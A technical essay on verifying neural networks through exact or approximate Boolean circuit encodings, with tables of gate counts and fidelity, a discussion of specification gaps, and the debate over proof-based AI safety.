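As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, neither the gates nor the choice between them has a useful slope, so training replaces both with smooth versions. A gate's smooth version is the probability that it outputs 1 if its inputs are independently 1 with probabilities p and q:

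- AND becomes pq.
- OR becomes p + q − pq.
- XOR becomes p + q − 2pq.

Each neuron has 16 trainable numbers, which determine positive weights that add up to 1. During training, the neuron outputs the weighted average of the 16 smooth gates. After training, it keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most ones.

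The resulting network is already a Boolean circuit. Each gate needs at most four clauses, so the formula grows in proportion to the number of gates. Counting is needed only to compare the classes.

The table compares circuit sizes. The figure for the 2024 network comes from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), and the others come from Benamira and colleagues.

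| Network | Images | Test accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates (2022), small | MNIST | 97.69% | 48,000 |
| Logic gates (2022), large | MNIST | 98.47% | 384,000 |
| Truth Table Net, small | MNIST | 97.44% | 34,000 |
| Truth Table Net, large | MNIST | 98.32% | 188,000 |
| Binarized network (*FINN*) | MNIST | 98.40% | 5.28 million |
| Logic gates (2022), largest | CIFAR-10 | 62.14% | 5.12 million |
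| Truth Table Net | CIFAR-10 | 70.75% | 189 million |
| Convolutional logic gates (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 85% | under 29 million |
| Binarized network | CIFAR-10 | 91.00% | 87.4 billion |

The MNIST gate counts for logic gate networks and Truth Table Net leave out the final layer. For Truth Table Net, a solver also has to handle that layer's 360,000 gates in the small version and 2.9 million in the large one, far more than in the rest of the network.

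#### From soft gates to the final circuit

The final circuit can be less accurate than the soft network that produced it. Rüttgers and colleagues attribute part of this loss to the 16 weights. For example, a neuron might give weight 0.4 to the gate that passes on A, 0.3 to the gate that passes on B, and 0.3 to A OR B.

| A | B | Soft output | Keep A | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
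| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The soft neuron is closest to OR, but keeping the largest weight gives the function A. Instead, Rüttgers and colleagues train four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each row of the truth table, and round each to 0 or 1, which gives OR in this example.

The four-number method also helps preserve the training signal in deep networks. Each of the 16 gates has an opposite, such as NAND for AND, and the slopes of the two cancel when their weights are similar. With random starting weights, the training signal in a 40-layer network shrank to about 10⁻³⁴ of its size. Starting every neuron close to a gate that passes on its first input reduces the shrinkage for both methods. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a convolutional network five times the usual depth reached more than 1.3 times the original method's accuracy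 when trained with the four-number method.

In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that rounding each neuron to its highest-weighted gate can produce a circuit far from the best one, even if the soft network is optimal and every neuron puts almost all its weight on one gate. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons each give weight 0.99 to the constant 0 and 0.01 to the constant 1, so their soft outputs add up to 10. If the ideal total is 10, the soft network is perfect, but rounding turns every neuron into 0 and the total becomes 0. A circuit with ten ones and 990 zeros would have been correct.

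Switching to hard gates before training ends improves accuracy somewhat. In one of Gerlach's CIFAR-10 networks, choosing the gates only at the end gave 64.63% accuracy, while switching all of them at once during training gave 66.41%. A more elaborate method, which estimates how each switch will affect the loss and makes the favourable ones first, gave 66.25%.

The gap between the soft network and the circuit lowers accuracy, but it does not weaken a proof as long as the verified circuit is also the one that runs.

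#### Verifying logic gate networks

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used a SAT solver to check properties of pairs of inputs. They trained classifiers on tables of personal data, such as records for predicting income or credit risk, and asked whether changing only a sensitive attribute could change the answer. Their requirement for a network f is

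for all x, x′: similar(x, x′) and conf(x) > κ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Two inputs are similar for fairness if they differ only in the sensitive attribute, and for robustness if each numerical feature differs by at most a few steps. The confidence conf(x) is the number of ones in the winning class's group of output bits divided by the number of ones in all groups. The formula contains two copies of the network, along with circuits that sort the output bits to compare the counts. Kresse and colleagues repeated the search with different confidence thresholds κ and found approximately the lowest confidence above which the requirement always holds.

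This covers every possible pair of inputs, whereas each robustness result above covers the inputs near one image. However, the networks are small, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. The fairness search for ethnicity finished within the eight-hour limit for all networks except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the German Credit data, which has the most features. On the income data, the largest networks were about 83% accurate. A larger output layer made verification much slower, while larger earlier layers made little difference.

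A guarantee that applies only above a certain confidence is empty if no input reaches that confidence. Kresse and colleagues checked for this by searching for an input that did. In the two-class income data, no input reached the required confidence when numerical features could change by four or five steps.

#### A circuit for every parameter setting

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) describe a model that draws Boolean circuits at random. Its parameters set the probabilities with which each neuron picks its two inputs and its gate, and every draw is a valid circuit whatever the parameters are. They prove that, for any Boolean function, a large enough model can be given parameters that make it draw a correct circuit with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the function depends on at most log B of its B inputs, a number of neurons proportional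 to B log B is enough.

The guarantee covers only the form of the result, not its correctness, and the second theorem does not show that training will find suitable parameters. In tests on small Boolean functions, the model reproduced the whole truth table in 97.1% of cases, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ordinary ReLU networks.

Li and colleagues also examined the hidden neurons of those ReLU networks. One bit can represent a neuron without losing information only if the neuron takes at most two values over all 0/1 inputs. About 10% of the neurons in the first hidden layer and about 20% of all hidden neurons met this condition. Most hidden neurons therefore need more than one bit, even though the networks were trained on purely Boolean tasks.

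### Approximate conversion of an ordinary network

Approximate conversion replaces a trained network with a Boolean function that behaves similarly. One approach treats the network as a black box, running it on many inputs and fitting a decision tree or a set of rules to the outputs. Another converts the network neuron by neuron.

Briscoe, Rague and colleagues (2021), in *Specialized Neural Network Pruning for Boolean Abstractions*, take the second approach for networks with 0/1 inputs. They replace each sigmoid with a step at 0 and turn the resulting neurons into a Boolean graph, either a decision diagram or an and-inverter graph (a circuit of AND and NOT gates). Compiling one neuron with n inputs can take time proportional to n·2^(n/2), so they first look for neurons they can treat as constant.

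Some neurons are constant after the replacement. If the smallest possible sum is at least 0, the neuron always outputs 1. Others vary only slightly. For example, a sigmoid neuron with bias 0 and a single weight of 0.5 outputs either 0.5 or 0.62, and Briscoe and colleagues replace it with the constant 0.56, the sigmoid of its average sum. They add such constants to the biases of the next layer, which may make further neurons constant. If a share x of a neuron's inputs is constant, the exponent falls from n/2 to (1 − x)n/2. Considering only the largest weights saves more time but further reduces accuracy.

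#### Fidelity

The fidelity of an approximation is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original network. It depends on which inputs one counts, such as a set of test images or all possible inputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each 90% accurate but never make a mistake on the same input, they agree on only 80% of inputs.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of ReLU shows how fidelity falls. The first neuron is that of Shi and colleagues with a ReLU, and the second outputs 1 if it receives at least 0.6. Replacing the ReLU with a step gives these answers:

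| A | B | C | ReLU output | Original answer | Step output | Converted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the other four inputs | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks agree on six of the eight inputs, so the fidelity over all inputs is 75%. The conversion would be exact if the hidden neuron's bit were 1 only for ReLU outputs of at least 0.6. But if another neuron compared the same ReLU output with 0.5, one bit could not represent both comparisons.

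#### Why a proof does not transfer

A SAT solver can prove that the converted network always outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. The proof does not apply to the original network, which outputs 0 when A, B and C are all 1.

High fidelity does not close this gap. If a network with 256 input bits and its approximation agree on 10,000 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of all inputs. That could still be more than 10⁷³ inputs, and a single disagreement is enough for a counterexample.

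Fidelity can still bound how often the original network breaks a requirement. If the requirement applies to each input separately and the approximation provably meets it on every input, the original can break it only where the two disagree. With a fidelity of 99%, that happens at most 1% of the time, provided that the inputs come from the distribution used to measure fidelity.

Transferring a full proof from the approximation to the original network requires an error bound that holds for every input the requirement covers. Suppose each of the approximation's class scores is within δ of the original's. If the approximation's winning class always leads by more than 2δ, it also wins in the original, because the errors can reduce the lead by at most 2δ. If the approximation outputs only a class, both networks must give the same answer on every covered input.

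*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows one way to obtain such a bound. It compares a network with a reduced version in which only some components stay active and the rest are held constant. A verifier analyses both versions together on the same inputs and proves a limit on how far their outputs can differ within a region.

The same method could certify a Boolean approximation, but the verifier would have to analyse the original network as well, which the conversion was supposed to avoid. This can be worthwhile if the same bound can be reused for many questions about the circuit. For a single question, it may be easier to verify the original network directly, or to run the converted circuit in its place and accept its accuracy.

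## What a proof about the encoding leaves unproved

Suppose a Boolean encoding agrees with a network on every input and the solver works correctly. If the solver finds no counterexample, the network satisfies the specification on every input that the specification covers. The specification may still differ from what people want, or may leave out the inputs the network will receive in use.

### Three flipped pixels and "still looks like a 7"

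"At most three pixels differ from this image" is a cardinality constraint, and everyone who applies it gets the same answer. A user would rather have a guarantee that the network answers 7 for every image that still looks like a 7. That condition has no agreed formula, because people disagree about untidy digits and nobody can write down the rule they follow when judging them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with "harm", whose edge cases people dispute.

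The number of changed pixels is a poor measure of whether an image still shows the same digit. Shifting a 12-pixel-tall vertical stroke sideways by one pixel changes 24 pixels but leaves the digit the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A limit of 20 changed pixels therefore excludes some harmless changes and allows some that produce a different digit.

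If an allowed change turns an image into a different digit, a robustness proof guarantees a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 random MNIST test images and tried to turn each into a different digit while limiting how much any pixel could change. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the new image agreed on a different digit. The table shows the success rates for changes found by a program and changes made with human help.

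| Largest change to a pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) | By program | With human help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network that is provably robust on the original image must give the altered image the old label, which is now wrong. The larger of the two limits in Jia and Rinard's MNIST results is 0.3, so higher verified accuracy at that limit is not always an improvement. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by the program and 12% of those altered with human help.

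A better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit. With such a measure and one example of each digit, anyone could classify an image by finding the nearest example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues prove. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming the task by hand.

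A second neural network can describe realistic changes, such as different weather in a photograph, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is then only as good as that network. A language model can also translate a written requirement into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that such translations often have the wrong meaning even though their syntax is usually correct. A solver can prove a mistranslated formula as easily as a correct one, which creates false assurance.

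This difficulty helps explain why so many verification results concern robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes functional specifications as often impractical or impossible to write, whereas local robustness is well defined.

### Rounding the input

Suppose a program prepares photographs for a network by turning each pixel's grey level, from 0 to 255, into a bit that is 1 if the level is at least 128. A solver then proves that flipping up to three bits of one image never changes the network's answer. The table shows what the proof means for the original photograph.

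| Change to the photograph | Flipped bits | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels go from 127 to 128 | 4 | No |
| Three pixels go from 0 to 255 | 3 | Yes |
| Every pixel at 0 goes to 127 | 0 | Yes |

Nobody would notice the change from 127 to 128, but rounding turns it into four flipped bits, which may change the network's output. Rounding can also erase a difference that people see clearly. A 7 drawn at level 120 on a black background becomes a list of zeros, so the network must give it the same output as an empty image. No proof about the bits can reveal this mistake, because the digit disappears before the network receives its input.

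To close the gap, the specification has to start from the grey levels, and the encoding has to include the rounding, as in the work of Narodytska and colleagues. If the network runs on unrounded pixels and someone rounds them only for verification, the proof is about a different function.

Rounding loses no information the classifier needs if it separates values exactly where the classifier does. Darwiche's example is a decision tree that compares age with 18 and 40, and body mass index with 25, 27 and 30. These thresholds create three age ranges and four index ranges, and the tree gives everyone within each of the 12 combinations the same decision. Such ranges usually don't exist for a neuron, because it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. For the neuron x + y ≥ 1 with real inputs between 0 and 1, any division of x and y into finitely many ranges leaves at least one combination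 with inputs on both sides of the boundary.

Even without rounding, it can be unclear which function the encoding should match. VNN-LIB, the language used for verification problems in the competition VNN-COMP, refers to a network in a separate file, so a verifier can work on the same file that runs in practice. But *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that the usual file format, ONNX, has no formal semantics. Since no mathematical definition settles what function a file describes, an encoding is exact only under a particular reading of the file.

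### Near 200 images or over all inputs

A proof of robustness around a test image covers only that image's neighbourhood. If 200 test images are a random sample and the proof succeeds for 180 of them, we can estimate that it would succeed for roughly 86% to 94% of new images from the same source, but a guarantee for any particular new image requires a new proof.

New images rarely fall inside a neighbourhood that a solver has verified. Geng and colleagues found that verified neighbourhoods of MNIST training images contained 0% of the test images. Two ordinary images of the same digit usually differ more than an image and its nearest counterexample do. In one of their examples, a test image of a 1 differs from the closest training image by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel. That training image has a counterexample that differs from it by at most 0.2 in every pixel.

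Geng and colleagues cover larger regions by defining them by which of the network's neurons are active or inactive. For each digit, they record which ReLU neurons are active on at least a share δ of its training images and which are inactive on at least that share. An image follows the digit's pattern if every recorded neuron is in its recorded state. The table shows how many test images follow the pattern for 0.

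| δ | Images of 0 (out of 980) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 |

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. A verifier can then try to prove that the network gives the right label to every possible input that follows the pattern. Patterns verified this way covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images.

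These proofs show that every input with the pattern for 1 gets the answer 1, but such an input need not look like a 1. One test image has the verified pattern for 1, although its official label is 7. Geng and colleagues use it as an example of imperfect data, but that is a judgement about the image and does not follow from the proof.

An ACAS Xu aircraft network has only a few inputs. Even so, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows that the input values for which "weak left" is the correct advice form an irregular region that would be impractical to define by hand.

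A claim about all 0/1 inputs doesn't require defining which images are meaningful. If it holds for every input, it also holds for every digit anyone could draw. But if it fails, the counterexample may look like random noise. Tramèr and colleagues assign images that people cannot label to a "garbage class". A digit classifier has no such class, so its output for noise is neither a correct digit nor a useful mistake.

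Averages over all inputs can be especially misleading. Suppose 10⁵⁰ of the 10⁷⁷ possible images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels look like digits. A network could violate a requirement on all of these and satisfy it on every other image, and the share of violations would be only one in 10²⁷. The average robustness that Shi and colleagues computed has the same weakness.

Extra clauses can sometimes exclude impossible inputs. For personal records, a clause might rule out anyone under ten who has a doctorate. If the clauses allow every record that can occur, a proof holds for all real records, even if the clauses also allow some impossible ones. The solver may then report counterexamples that could never occur.

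### Answering questions and understanding

The diagram Shi and colleagues compiled to tell zeros from ones has 28,735 edges. A computer can use it to count inputs or find pixels that guarantee an answer, such as the three white pixels in one image of a zero. A person reading it edge by edge would learn little about how the network makes its decisions.

The complete reason for a single decision may also be too complex for people to interpret, as Darwiche notes. Prime-implicant explanations are simpler, but there can be very many. If all 21 inputs of a majority function are 1, any 11 of them are enough to guarantee the output, which gives 352,716 explanations. A person would just say that more than half of the inputs are 1. This summary is short because it uses counting, which a formula of AND, OR and NOT has to spell out.

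Finding one explanation with no unnecessary parts takes at most one SAT query per input. The method tries dropping each value in turn and uses the solver to check whether the remaining values still guarantee the answer. The order can affect the explanation's length. For the function A ∨ (B ∧ C) with all inputs 1, dropping A first leads to {B = 1, C = 1}, although {A = 1} is shorter.

Finding the shortest explanation is harder. It requires deciding whether some set of k input values keeps the answer the same for every setting of the other inputs. Problems of the form "there is … such that for every …" belong to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multilayer networks and NP-complete for decision trees. The problem is easy for a single neuron, because one can fix the inputs that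 push the sum towards the actual output, starting with the largest weights, until the remaining inputs can no longer change the result.

Finding the smallest circuit equivalent to a given one is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its smallest equivalent circuit is the constant 0. For formulas, Buchfuhrer and Umans proved that finding the smallest equivalent is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Even a small circuit can be hard to understand. Someone who saw the 320 gates that multiply two 8-bit numbers without labels would not recognize them as multiplication.

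### The dispute over proof as a route to AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over very powerful AI, because no system can do what is provably impossible. Their approach relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One checker for general mathematical proofs has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore write the specifications themselves, with AI assistance, and let an untrusted AI search for proofs.

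They do not expect to verify large neural networks directly, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy. They think the strength of neural networks is learning by gradient descent, and that ordinary software could run the learned algorithm just as well. They want AI tools to extract that algorithm as code and prove the code correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted a Python program from a network that had learned addition. A proof then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. But addition already has a mathematical definition, and extracting a digit classifier's code would not provide one for a 7.

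Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts: a specification, a verifier and a model of the world. Without a world model, one can only specify how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, as robustness and equivalence do, but safety often depends on what happens after the output. The framework rates verifiers from 0 to 10 and specifications from 0 to 7, according to how much safety they would provide. An exact robustness proof would reach level 9 for verification, but robustness would reach only level 3 as a specification, the level for limited properties that people write by hand.

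Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, nobody can define correct object recognition for a self-driving car, but people can define a collision. The proof then needs assumptions about the sensors, the road and other drivers. They also argue that people do not have to understand the system or the proof, as long as they understand the short program that checks the proof. An unreadable circuit is then acceptable, but people still have to understand the specification.

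Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs can at best describe simplified and uncertain models of the world. The reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that programming errors would not make its software fail, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor was defective. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but he considers modelling and specification the harder problems.

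In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds describes substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. An exact Boolean encoding helps only with the second gap. Hatfield-Dodds also considers models with billions of parameters far too large for verification tools. In this view, a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

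The reply mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model correctly predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature. The extra clauses for personal records work the same way, since they may allow too much but must not exclude anything real. The reply also recommends specifying the states a system must avoid, rather than everything people want from it. It concedes that natural language is too open for this approach to produce safe chatbots, and recommends the approach for uses such as electricity grids and supply chains.

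The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to prove something useful. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls the idea that a model can be both "risible", and says a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system in operation. The point about monitoring is weak, because a proof depends on assumptions and a monitor can detect when they fail. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

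Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because computers have finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct for a network with 0/1 inputs and a precise requirement, because checking every input is a proof. But the proof may be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is not evidence of a violation. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a limit on every sound verification system that no amount of computing power can remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. That limit does not affect a fixed Boolean network, because checking every input would always settle the question.

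*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee under stated assumptions, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

The British research agency ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme stopped seeking a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. General AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme instead expanded its verification tools, including those for software and hardware.

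In the May 2026 revision of the *Safeguarded AI* plan, Ammann predicts that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Users will also need evidence that a proof is about the system they are using. Ammann accepts that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes training a second function as a certificate instead. For example, if the function measures a quantity similar to energy that can never increase, the system cannot move from a low-energy safe region to a high-energy dangerous one. Checking such a certificate is much easier than finding it.

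Dalrymple's leading candidate for demonstrating the tools is a formally verified firewall to protect power grids and other infrastructure. A firewall processes bits according to explicit rules, so its specification does not have to define, for example, what a 7 looks like. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks. The risks from machine learning systems used for those tasks would still need another solution.
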